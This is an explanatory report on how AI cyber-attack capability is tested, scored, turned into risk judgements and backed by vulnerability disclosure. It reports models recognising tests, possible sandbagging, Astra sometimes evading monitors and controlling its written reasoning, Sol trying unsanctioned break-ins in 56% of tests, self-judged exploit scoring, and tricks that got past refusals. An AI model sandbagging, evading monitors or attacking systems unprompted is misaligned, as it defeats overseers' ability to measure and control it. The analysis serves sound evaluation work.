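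The 72.4% is more relevant to an attacker with many crashes, who needs only one that can be exploited, because Mythos Preview very consistently picked out the best ones. The 4.4% is more useful to a maintainer who wants to know how dangerous a typical crash is. Neither figure applies to a complete, up-to-date browser. The flaws already had fixes, another model had supplied the crashes, and the test left out the process sandbox that normally keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. Carlini and colleagues also describe a browser exploit in which Mythos Preview chained four vulnerabilities and escaped such sandboxes, but this is a single case and is not among the 181.

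Oddly, Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 4.4% to 12.0% when Anthropic removed the two best flaws. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suggested that Sonnet identified the two as promising, got stuck on them, and did better when it had to look elsewhere. That may be right, but when Anthropic re-ran the full test for the Opus 4.8 card, Sonnet scored 8.8%, and the difference between 8.8% and 12.0% could easily be due to chance.

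The same test has since become too easy. Opus 4.8 produced 22 full exploits in 250 trials, Opus 5 produced 131, Mythos 5 produced 221, and Mythos 5.1, in September 2026, produced 245. Anthropic's cards for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 do not give results for the variant without the two flaws, or say how many different flaws the successful exploits used. So a reader cannot tell whether 245 exploits reflect broader skill or a nearly perfect record with the same two flaws. Repeating the variant would show which, and might also keep the test useful for longer, since Mythos Preview scored well below the maximum on it.

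### What can corrupt a score

A model may pass a test because the answer was in its training data. Mythos 5.1's training data runs to June 2026, months after Mozilla had repaired the Firefox flaws, so it could have included the repairs and anything people wrote about them. Part of the rise from 181 to 245 might come from this, and Anthropic's account of the test does not address it. Evaluators can look for signs of recall in the transcripts, as Carlini and colleagues did when Mythos Preview cited published walkthroughs for some Linux flaws. According to Wang and colleagues, the AI judge that reads each ExploitGym transcript is also meant to reject attempts that reproduce a known public exploit. These checks catch copying that leaves a trace, but they may miss cases where a model learned the idea behind an exploit in training and wrote its own version. Testing on flaws that became public after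 the training data ended is more reliable.

The marking may also be wrong, as Anthropic's was on Cybench. Comparing an older model's uncorrected score with a newer model's corrected one would show progress that came partly from the change in marking. The Cybench chart in the Mythos Preview card also uses 10 attempts per puzzle for Mythos Preview and 30 for the other models. The difference is harmless here because Mythos Preview never failed, but it would matter if the scores were close.

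A more serious worry is that in Anthropic's recent ExploitGym results, in the cards for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the model that attempts an exploit also judges whether it used the intended flaw. Wang and colleagues had checked their judges against human reviewers, but here the judge changes with every model in the chart. If a newer model is a more lenient judge, or is better at arguing that its own exploit qualifies, its score rises even if it is no better at attacking. Using one judge for all the models, and having people check a sample from each, would remove most of the doubt.

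A model can also succeed by a route that the designers did not intend, and counting such successes changes the comparison between models. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks through the intended flaw and Opus 4.6 solved 15, a ratio of about ten to one. When success through any flaw counts, the totals are 226 and 36, and the ratio falls to about six to one. Finding another flaw in the target is still a real attack skill. If a model instead succeeds through the test setup, such as by finding the answer file, evaluators should remove that success from both counts and report how many they removed.

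Finally, the model may recognise the test. In a test of propensity, this could make it look better behaved than it is. In its assessment of Opus 4.6, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic conceded that the model might assist with misuse more often in realistic conditions. It also suggested that suspecting a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would be just as careful with real users. When Anthropic altered the model's internal workings to suppress its awareness of being tested, the model mentioned tests less often, but its unspoken awareness hardly changed. Counting these mentions is therefore a poor way to measure test awareness.

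A model that recognises a capability test may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1. This is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic also reports that the model is among the best it has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden tasks undetected. Monitors would be most likely to miss sandbagging by a model with those skills. The keep-trying prompts provide a small independent check. They raised Mythos 5.1's ExploitBench average by only 0.81 of a capability, so stopping early probably didn't lower its score much, although it could still have held back in other ways. It also had very little room to hold back on the Firefox test, where it achieved 245 full exploits out of 250.

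### A checklist for a single result

The table lists what an evaluator should state with each published result and what Anthropic stated in the April card about Mythos Preview on Firefox 147.

| What to state | Mythos Preview on Firefox 147 |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | The final version, by the card's general rule |
| Which safeguards were on, including training to refuse and automatic filters | Unclear, because the card uses one word for both |
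| What the model knew at the start | 50 categories of crashes, with the crashes themselves |
| Tools and prompts | JavaScript engine, test environment and a tool for thinking between steps; prompt described but not printed |
| Which of the target's defences were on | No process sandbox or other outer layers of defence |
| Limits on tokens, turns and time | Not stated |
| Number of attempts, and whether the score is an average or a best result | Five from each category, 250 in all, each counted separately |
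| What counts as success, and who or what marks it | Three grades defined; marker not named |
| How many different tasks or flaws lie behind the successes | Four flaws, two of them behind almost every success |
| Uncertainty | No interval in the text, though readers can calculate one from the number of trials |
| Any human help during the attempts | Not stated for this test |
| Checks for memorised answers, unintended routes and recognition of the test | Review of the runs revealed the reliance on two flaws; no check for memory described |

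## Turning test results into a judgement of risk

Even a fully documented test result only describes what a model did in a test. To decide whether to release the model, or how much to worry about it, someone has to turn the result into a judgement of risk. Most developers compare their results with a capability threshold they wrote in advance. A few researchers try to estimate the expected damage in dollars.

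### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It based this on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments, and published no scores with the announcement. On 1 September it announced that Astra "meets" the Critical threshold.

OpenAI does not say which of the two Critical conditions Astra meets, but its explanation of the finding closely follows the first, which concerns working zero-day exploits for many hardened systems. The table compares that wording with the evidence in the announcement and in the system card published two days later.

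| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Full marks on ExploitBench | Astra builds working exploits | The flaws were already public, and Astra may have remembered some |
| 20 newer flaws in the same browser engine | The skill is not just memory, and Astra used two zero-days along the way | It is one piece of software |
| 10 of 22 targets on Sandbox Bench | Astra exploits zero-days in several kinds of software | OpenAI does not rely on this software alone for protection, so the targets may not count as hardened |
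| Expert-led browser test | Astra found new flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the computer | It is one browser |
| Expert-led operating-system test | Astra found new flaws in a hardened system and went from ordinary user to full control | The attacker must already be on the machine |
| Irregular's outside tests | Astra's zero-days affected browsers, phones and cloud databases | Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets |

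The risk judgement is based mostly on the two expert-led tests. In ordinary AI-assisted research, a specialist suggests where to look and stops the model from following dead ends. According to the card, OpenAI forbade this and allowed its experts only to supervise for safety and check the results. Astra received a goal, the target's source code, working copies of the software, standard research tools and web access. It could also run up to 64 subagents, which are helper copies working in parallel.

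Astra had a working browser exploit after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that release. This took another 12 hours. The operating-system exploit took less than 12 hours.

This is strong evidence that Astra can break well-protected, widely used software almost unaided. The experts stepped in once, when they noticed that the first browser copy was too easy to exploit, but an attacker would probably have noticed this too as soon as the exploit failed on a real browser. The elapsed times are a poor guide to cost, because 64 subagents running for 41 hours would amount to about 2,600 hours of work.

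A bigger problem is that the card doesn't state how many targets Astra tried or how often it failed. It mentions "several" evaluations of this kind and describes two successes, which would be much more alarming if Astra had tried only two targets than if it had tried ten.

OpenAI's experts therefore had to decide that these systems counted as "many" and were hardened enough, even though Irregular had no success against fully hardened targets. Irregular's result may reflect a stricter standard for "hardened" or a smaller computing budget. OpenAI gives no rule for combining the evidence and writes only that "all together" it led to the conclusion. The conclusion seems reasonable, but other experts could have concluded only "cannot rule out" from the same results.

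### Who has to prove what

By then the wording mattered less, because OpenAI had been treating Astra as possibly Critical since 7 August. It had paused some internal work and set up monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. The announcement on 1 September confirmed a classification OpenAI was already acting on.

Treating a threshold as crossed until someone has ruled it out shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who has to show that the model lacks the ability. That is hard to show, since a model may fail a test only because the testers used poor tools or stopped too early. If a threshold instead counts only once someone has shown that the model crossed it, people who want restrictions have to produce the evidence, and the developer can carry on in the meantime.

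Whether the stricter rule is worthwhile depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Let p be the probability that the model really is that capable, D the loss from unnecessary precautions, and H the expected harm from treating a dangerous model as safe. Precautions are worthwhile when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × D, or equivalently when p is greater than D / (D + H). If H is 19 times D, precautions are worthwhile once p exceeds 5%. The figure of 19 is invented, but the example shows why a developer might reasonably act long before it is sure.

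Precautions can slow a developer's work. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and did not restart a large training run for future versions until 28 August. Outsiders also learn little from the phrase "cannot rule out", which is compatible with a probability of 5% or 95%. And the rule constrains a developer only if there is some standard for ruling a level out, and neither of OpenAI's announcements describes a result that would have met one. Without such a standard, a less careful company could run a few weak tests and declare the level ruled out.

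### Expected loss

A finding of "Critical" determines which safeguards a developer must have, but it is not an estimate of harm. For that, the calculation in the earlier ransomware example needs only one change, which is to split the number of attempts into attackers and attempts by each:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts by each × chance of success × loss per success

Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 criminal groups each attack five companies a year, succeed 10% of the time, and cause $2 million of damage each time they succeed. The expected loss is 20 × 5 × 10% × $2m = $20 million a year. If a new model brings in ten more groups, doubles the number of attacks each group makes, and raises the success rate to 15%, the expected loss becomes 30 × 10 × 15% × $2m = $90 million a year.

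The loss has grown 4.5 times, but a test of the model's attack skills is most directly relevant to the chance that an attack succeeds. If that chance alone had changed, the loss would have risen to $30 million. The remaining threefold increase comes from the number of attackers and how often they attack, which also depend on things no benchmark measures, such as profits, the risk of arrest and the number of people available to negotiate ransoms.

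### A model of nine kinds of attack

In December 2025, a team led by the non-profit SaferAI published the most detailed attempt so far to put real numbers into this formula. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a general method with six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios that represents the wider risk.
2. Break each scenario into the four factors of the formula, and break the attack itself into stages.
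3. Estimate the loss in a world where attackers get no real help from AI.
4. Choose indicators, such as benchmark scores, that might show how much a model would help.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change at each level of the indicator.
6. Combine the answers by simulation, drawing each factor at random from the experts' ranges many thousands of times, to get a range of possible losses instead of one number.

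*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, with data theft, ransomware and sabotage of infrastructure in between. The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker techniques.

The team's most detailed scenario is ransomware against small firms. The table gives the team's estimates for each stage without AI, assuming the earlier stages have succeeded.

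| Stage | Most likely chance of success | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in through a flaw in an internet-facing system | 60% | 25–90% |
| Running the attackers' code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Exploring the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Gathering data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keeping control from outside | 90% | 80–100% |
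| Sending the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypting files and blocking recovery | 80% | 60–90% |

Multiplying the middle column gives a 6.4% chance that the whole attack succeeds. If ten groups each make 200 attacks a year and each success causes a loss of about $0.8 million, the baseline loss is about $102 million a year. Most of this is the cost of recovery. The ransom averages only $165,000 per successful attack, because the team assumes that about 30% of victims pay.

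Multiplying the stages' probabilities also compounds their uncertainty. The chance of success would be about 0.1% if every stage were at the bottom of its range and about 43% if every stage were at the top. Neither extreme is likely, but a long chain of uncertain steps cannot give a precise estimate.

Murray and colleagues checked the baseline's ransom figure against real-world data. If all ransomware crews earned as much per person as these ten groups, total ransoms would come to about $600 million a year. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis counted $813 million in 2024. The agreement is encouraging, but the check covers only ransoms, which make up about a fifth of the estimated loss.

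### From a benchmark score to a probability

To estimate the effect of AI, the team needed to link test scores to the factors in the formula. It used Cybench, the set of security puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty and chose five from each benchmark to mark levels of difficulty. An expert then imagined a model that could solve every task up to a given level and estimated, for example, how often criminals using it would get into a small firm's network.

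Some of these links are much more plausible than others.

| Factor | Benchmark | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | BountyBench | Well, since some tasks involve attacking internet-facing applications |
| Gaining administrator rights | BountyBench | Well, since some tasks are about this step |
| Moving to other machines | Cybench | Poorly, since only a few tasks involve several servers |
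| Number of groups and attempts | BountyBench | Indirectly, on the assumption that more people attack when the early steps get easier |
| Size of the ransom | Cybench | Hardly at all, as the team itself acknowledges |

The team assumed that only a future model would solve Cybench's hardest tasks, but models saturated the benchmark a few months later. For the factors tied to Cybench, the method can no longer distinguish Mythos Preview from a much stronger successor. Anyone applying the method to Astra would have to choose harder tests and question the experts again.

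### Human and simulated experts

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They made estimates for a scenario involving ransomware against small firms, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. The scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons, so the team did not repeat the exercise for the other eight scenarios. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for those instead, with prompts describing five security specialists, and asked one human expert to look for implausible answers.

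Only the ransomware scenario has estimates from both human and simulated experts. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, and the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one.

For this scenario, the simulated experts produced the following estimates of yearly loss. "Current AI" means the best scores available in October 2025.

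| AI available to attackers | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current AI | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| AI that solves the hardest tasks in both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million can't be compared directly with the baseline of $102 million, because the baseline is a product of best guesses and the $103 million is the peak of a simulated distribution. Their similarity therefore doesn't show that AI makes no difference. The two rows of the table can be compared, and the most likely loss nearly doubles from one to the other. But the high estimate for current AI is about 200 times the low one, and the ranges in the two rows overlap almost completely. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the simulated experts disagreed less than the humans did.

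The modelled risk is higher with current AI in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase is for phishing by amateurs. This is plausible because language models write convincing emails, but neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. The simulated experts' estimates must therefore rest mainly on prior knowledge about AI and phishing, and probably very little on the benchmark scores.

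In the models, risk is lower with AI than without it for state espionage and for ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts' stated reason was that current tools would hinder skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the high values and lowered the average. At least part of the apparent fall therefore comes from the method, and it would be a mistake to reassure a large company with it.

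### Whether people attack better with a model

A controlled study would measure uplift more directly. Researchers would randomly assign people to work with or without a model, give everyone the same targets and time, and count how many succeed in each group. No such study of attackers with a current frontier model appears to be public, and OpenAI's published evidence that Astra is Critical does not include one.

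Related studies show what one might look like. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares novices who have AI models with novices who do not, with experts, and with the models working alone. Its results are not evidence about hacking, but the design would transfer well. Including the models alone is particularly useful, because it shows whether the person adds anything. On the defensive side, *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) sets out a plan for testing how developers repair vulnerabilities with and without a model. It hypothesizes that developers with a model will work faster and find it helpful, but produce less secure repairs. If that is right, asking people whether a model helped them would be a poor substitute for checking their work.

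Anthropic has reported that engineers with no security training obtained working exploits from its model. This anecdote shows that this can happen, but there is no comparison group and no count of the people who tried and failed. Engineers at an AI company are also much better at using these models than most novices.

The expert-led tests of Astra provide some indirect evidence of uplift. If a model can produce a working browser exploit from a single instruction, someone who couldn't write the exploit can get it by giving that instruction, as long as the safeguards allow it. But an attacker also has to set up the software and tools, pay for the computing, and use the exploit against a victim without getting caught. A controlled study would show how many novices manage all of this.

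A large developer could afford such a study. If 10% of novices succeed without the model and 30% with it, researchers would need about 62 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Studying the most capable attackers this way would be close to impossible because, as Murray and colleagues point out, nobody can run a realistic trial of elite state hackers spying on their targets. A study also measures only models that already exist, which is one reason Murray's team prefers estimates based on benchmarks.

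### What remains after safeguards

Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the model's abilities, because they argue that determined attackers can get past safeguards. They also leave out new defences, arguing that attackers probably adopt AI faster than defenders do. Both assumptions are debatable and can greatly change the judgement of risk. The table continues the invented example.

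| Situation | Calculation | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 20 × 5 × 10% × $2m | $20m |
| Every attacker can use the model freely | 30 × 10 × 15% × $2m | $90m |
| Safeguards remove four-fifths of the increase | $20m + (1/5 × $70m) | $34m |
| Same safeguards, but a comparable open model already raises the loss to $60m | $60m + (1/5 × $30m) | $66m |
| No safeguards, but faster patching cuts the success rate to 5% | 30 × 10 × 5% × $2m | $30m |

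Safeguards save $56 million in the first case but only $24 million once a comparable model is freely available, because attackers can use the other model. A developer's own release then adds little harm, but every developer could make the same argument while the total keeps rising. Faster patching helps whichever model attackers use, but it does much less against zero-days, because there is no patch to install until someone finds and fixes the flaw.

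OpenAI has published figures about Astra's safeguards, but they can't be converted into a fraction like the four-fifths above. On a set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, an attacker making ten independent attempts would get past the refusals at least once about 59% of the time, but OpenAI also has automatic filters and can ban accounts. A finished exploit also takes much more than one successful prompt. When OpenAI tried previously reported tricks with the safeguards on, none led to a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench. New searches found tricks that produced help with exploits, and OpenAI says it has taken measures against them.

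Because of access limits, the remaining risk varies by user. With standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for approved defenders. For Daybreak Blue users, the main protections are OpenAI's decisions about whom to admit and its monitoring. A criminal who stole an approved user's account would bypass the admission decision, which is presumably why OpenAI requires stronger account security for the programme.

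The formula also leaves out attacks that a model makes without instructions. OpenAI tested for these after the Hugging Face incident by giving models very hard tasks and an opportunity to break into the surrounding systems instead. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but Astra's true rate may not be zero. After 100 tests without an attempt, for example, a true rate of 3% would still be plausible. Even a low rate could matter, because a widely used model carries out a vast number of tasks. AISI's simulations give another reason not to rely on the zero, since Astra made unsanctioned attacks in them more often than two earlier models did.

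OpenAI also uses a system that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. The system runs alongside the model, so harm can occur before it intervenes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and that it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. Astra may therefore be less likely than Sol to misbehave but harder to catch if it does.

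OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its leadership made this decision on the advice of an internal safety group, using a report of which only a summary is public. The company considered three disasters in particular: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. For each, it assessed whether Astra would save attackers skill, time, money or effort. The card's account of these scenarios doesn't estimate how likely any of them is, with or without the safeguards, so a bank supervisor can't learn from it how large OpenAI thinks the remaining risk is.

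### Whether to use numbers at all

One objection to estimates like SaferAI's is that they rest on too little data, because criminals do not publish their failures and victims often hide successful attacks. The experts are fallible too. One of the nine experts gave a figure three times lower than the baseline for a factor that AI was supposed to increase, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. The method also has difficulty with new kinds of attack, because it starts from attacks that already happen, and Murray and colleagues concede that experts are bad at estimating rare catastrophes. This matters because a few such catastrophes could account for much of the true expected loss.

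People may also quote "$103 million a year" as if it were a measurement, leaving out the range of $9 million to $1.75 billion that shows how little anyone knows. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that even the methods for anticipating how people might misuse these models "remain immature". If assessors have missed important scenarios, adding up the ones they thought of could be badly misleading.

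Murray and colleagues accept most of this and advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They argue that numbers let experts see where they disagree. Two people who both expect "significant" uplift may mean very different things, but if one expects 12 ransomware groups and the other expects 50, they can argue about the evidence for each number. Numbers can also be proved wrong, so if a risk model predicts ten times the damage and losses stay flat, its makers have to revise it. They point to aviation, where US rules require that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

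The comparison with aviation is optimistic, because aircraft makers have far more data about failures than anyone has about AI-assisted attacks. But the point about disagreement is good and also applies to threshold judgements. A company that calls a risk sufficiently small has made an estimate, even if it hasn't written it down. Outsiders can't check an unwritten estimate or compare it with what happens later.

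A possible compromise is to publish rough bands. Murray and colleagues describe a proposal by other researchers to rate likelihood and severity in steps that span orders of magnitude. The ransomware estimates can support about that much precision, since the highest is more than 100 times the lowest. For each of its three disasters, OpenAI could give one band for Astra without safeguards and another with them. The bands might well be wrong, but a supervisor could see how much of OpenAI's confidence depends on the safeguards continuing to work.

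## Publishing the evidence without publishing the attacks

A developer could publish rough bands of risk without helping attackers, but the evidence behind them is harder to publish safely. The most convincing proof that a model can break into a browser is an exploit that anyone can run, including an attacker. Anthropic faced this problem in April 2026, when over 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were unpatched. Carlini and colleagues described several of them without naming the software, and acknowledged that this makes some of their claims "difficult to verify".

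Security researchers usually practice coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the software's maker about a flaw privately and publish the details only once it is fixed or a deadline passes. This works well for a researcher who has found a handful of flaws, but when an AI developer has found thousands, the evidence comes out months after the announcement. Developers therefore combine coordinated disclosure with other methods.

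| Method | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed disclosure | Anyone can reproduce the flaw once the details are out | Everything until then |
| Total counts | The scale of the search, if the developer defines its terms | Whether a particular flaw is real or serious |
| Patched examples | These flaws were real and worth fixing | Whether they are typical |
| Named reviewers | Someone with a reputation to lose has checked | Whether a reviewer whom the developer did not hire would agree |
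| Confidential annexes | Selected readers have seen the details | Everything, for everyone else |
| Hash commitments | The developer had a certain file on a certain date | What is in the file, until the developer reveals it |

Patched examples are the easiest to check, but they would be a skewed sample even if the developer didn't pick the most impressive ones. Simple flaws and flaws in projects with enough staff probably get fixed first.

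*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details of their tests confidentially with outside bodies such as national AI safety institutes. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, which gives defenders early access to Mythos Preview, at first had to keep their findings inside the programme. According to Quartz (2026), the partners had wanted this rule, partly because they feared that publicity would make them targets. Anthropic relaxed it in May, after lawmakers and others argued that secrecy put smaller organisations at a disadvantage.

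Someone who finds a flaw can also announce that it exists without describing it. In July 2025, Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, began publicly naming the vendor, the product and the deadline within a week of reporting a flaw. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) had "mixed feelings" about the change. Outsiders can now see when a vendor is late, but attackers also learn where to look.

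### How a hash commitment works

Suppose a baker wants to prove that she had a recipe before a competition, without letting her rivals read it.

1. She saves the recipe as a file.
2. She runs the file through a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short string of letters and digits. The one Anthropic used in April, a version of SHA-3, gives 56 characters.
3. She publishes only the string. Nobody has a practical way to work back from it to the recipe.
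4. After the competition, she publishes the recipe.
5. Anyone can put the recipe through the same formula and compare the strings. If she had changed 200 grams of sugar to 210, the new string would look nothing like the old one.

If the strings match, she had exactly this recipe when she published the first string, because nobody has a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-3 hash. But the file has to be hard to guess. If her rivals knew she was using one of 50 standard recipes, they could hash all 50 and see which one matched. A vulnerability report with pages of technical detail is too hard to guess this way.

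Carlini and colleagues published 15 such hashes, for documents that include browser exploits, a way past a phone's lock screen and flaws in cryptography libraries. They promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. For any flaw that Anthropic had reported by the day of the post, that deadline had passed by 20 August 2026.

A hash proves very little until the developer reveals the document, and Carlini and colleagues point out that the document could even be empty. Once it is public, outsiders can try the exploit on the old version of the software. But the hash does not show that the flaw is severe, that the model found it without help, or that it is typical of the thousands of others. A developer could also publish many hashes and reveal only the documents with the most impressive results.

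Anthropic's later ledger makes that trick harder. It listed 7,349 hashes on 2 November 2026, and according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company never removes one, so readers can see how many remain unrevealed. Each hidden document includes the model's original severity rating, so Anthropic cannot quietly change it later. But if Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, readers see only the hash and a date. The commitment dates also come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash, so a sceptical reader can rely instead on the date of an independent copy of the page.

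### The disclosure dashboard

The ledger is part of a dashboard where Anthropic (2026) tracks the flaws that Mythos Preview and its other models have found in open-source software. Anthropic launched the dashboard in May, and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) copied the first totals to a public mailing list, so outsiders have a baseline that Anthropic does not control. The May number of candidates comes from Anthropic's Glasswing update of the same day.

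| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws, before any checking | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |
| Identifiers in catalogues of known flaws | 88 patched flaws had one | 733 identifiers |

The November identifiers are 230 CVE records, from the standard international catalogue, and 503 advisories on GitHub, the code-hosting site. One flaw can have both, so the 733 identifiers may cover fewer than 733 flaws. Most of the identifiers were still private, and the dashboard listed only about 95 of the CVE records.

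Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the reported flaws, up from 6% in May. More than 98% of all candidates, the base Anthropic used in April, were still unpatched. Some candidates are not real flaws, but almost all the secrecy that made the April claims hard to check remained seven months later.

The backlog is also growing. Between the two dates, Anthropic's models produced about 91 new candidates a day, while about 21 a day were reported to maintainers. Anthropic says the main bottleneck is human review, and some maintainers have asked it to slow down.

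Not all 5,087 reports are confirmed flaws, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them straight to maintainers without an independent check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 94% of them real, but that share includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one. Some of the dashboard's totals fell between October and November because Anthropic stopped counting many reports that it found were duplicates. The correction makes the dashboard more credible, but it also means that the earlier totals were too high.

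About three weeks after the launch, Patrick Garrity reported in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the ledger gave details of only 27 fixed flaws and that ten findings were past the 90-day limit without publication. A FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had announced in April was also missing, though it was on the dashboard by November. In several cases, the patch seemed to be older than Anthropic's report, so someone else may have found the flaw first. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but readers could check his claims against the ledger.

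The deadlines have continued to slip. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by 22 May, nearly 1,000 reports from that period would have had no known fix by November, though some may have been duplicates or false alarms. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that Anthropic was giving maintainers 30 more days for serious flaws that had already passed the 90-day limit. The extension protects users of the unpatched software, but it also means that outsiders cannot count on seeing the evidence by the promised date.

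### How far the April claims have held up

In April, Anthropic claimed to have found thousands of high- and critical-severity flaws. It also claimed over a thousand additional critical flaws by extrapolating from the 198 reviewed reports. Tom's Hardware criticised the small sample.

The first claim looks roughly right. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 findings in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 real and 1,094 (62.4% of those checked) high or critical. Anthropic estimated that, at that rate, the full set would include nearly 3,900 serious flaws. This is still an extrapolation, but from a sample almost nine times as large as the earlier one.

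The second claim is much less secure. The dashboard compares the model's ratings with those of the outside firms for 1,868 flaws.

| Claude's rating | Flaws | Firm agreed | Firm rated it lower | Firm rated it higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 302 | 170 (56%) | 132 | – |
| High | 1,128 | 1,079 (96%) | 35 | 14 |
| Medium | 404 | 367 (91%) | 2 | 35 |
| Low | 34 | 27 (79%) | – | 7 |

Overall agreement is 88%, almost the same as April's 89%. But most of these flaws are in the "high" row, where agreement is highest, and the firms accepted little more than half of the model's "critical" ratings. Altogether they rated 189 flaws critical, well short of a thousand. There may be more among the thousands of findings the firms have confirmed that are not in this table.

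Of the flaws in the table that Claude rated high or critical, the firms also rated 96% high or critical, compared with 62% in May. Much of the difference is probably due to selection, because the table covers only flaws on the ledger. The ledger lists findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic prioritizes the serious ones. Findings that a firm rejected or downgraded would often never reach it. The May figure is therefore the better guide to how much to trust an unreviewed severity rating.

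The largest count of flaws has the least public evidence behind it. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times higher, because only a limited number of partners answered its survey. Many of the partners searched their own software, which they can examine better than anyone else, but outsiders have no ledger of these findings.

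### Shorter deadlines

In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic both announced shorter deadlines. The table compares these deadlines with the policy in OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025).

| Organisation | Limit in late 2026 | Announced change |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days, fixed or not | 60 days from 2 February 2027, 30 days from 3 January 2028 |
| Anthropic | 90 days | For flaws reported from 1 January 2027: 30 days if high or critical, otherwise 45 |
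| OpenAI (policy of June 2025) | None by default | – |

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also shortens the usual wait between a patch and publication of the full technical details to 30 days. If a maintainer fixes a serious flaw on the last permitted day, outsiders would normally wait 60 days for those details instead of the 135 under the old rules. Anthropic can still grant extensions.

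The case for shorter deadlines is that secrecy protects users less than it used to. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes Anthropic as saying that a flaw one model can find is "increasingly likely to be found by another". Project Zero adds that a patch already shows attackers where the flaw is. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) explains that the team now assumes attackers can turn a patch into an exploit immediately. Project Zero concedes that this is an exaggeration, but Mythos Preview built an exploit for one known Linux flaw in under a day. If capable attackers can do the same, withholding the details after a patch mainly hinders weaker attackers and people trying to check the developer's claims.

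The burden falls on maintainers, and the security researcher Marcus Hutchins told ITPro that they may eventually "burn out and give up". Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden switch would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers, and that a harsh deadline could push them to fix the flaws it reported before more serious ones. Project Zero responded by phasing in the change over more than a year. That seems sensible, since publishing a flaw before it is fixed gives outsiders better evidence but directly puts the software's users at risk.

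OpenAI left its disclosure timelines open-ended because it expected complex flaws to need more time and more cooperation with maintainers. It reserved the right to publish in some circumstances, such as when the public interest calls for it. If this policy still applies, outsiders have no date by which they can expect to examine the zero-days behind Astra's Critical rating.

### Reporting standards

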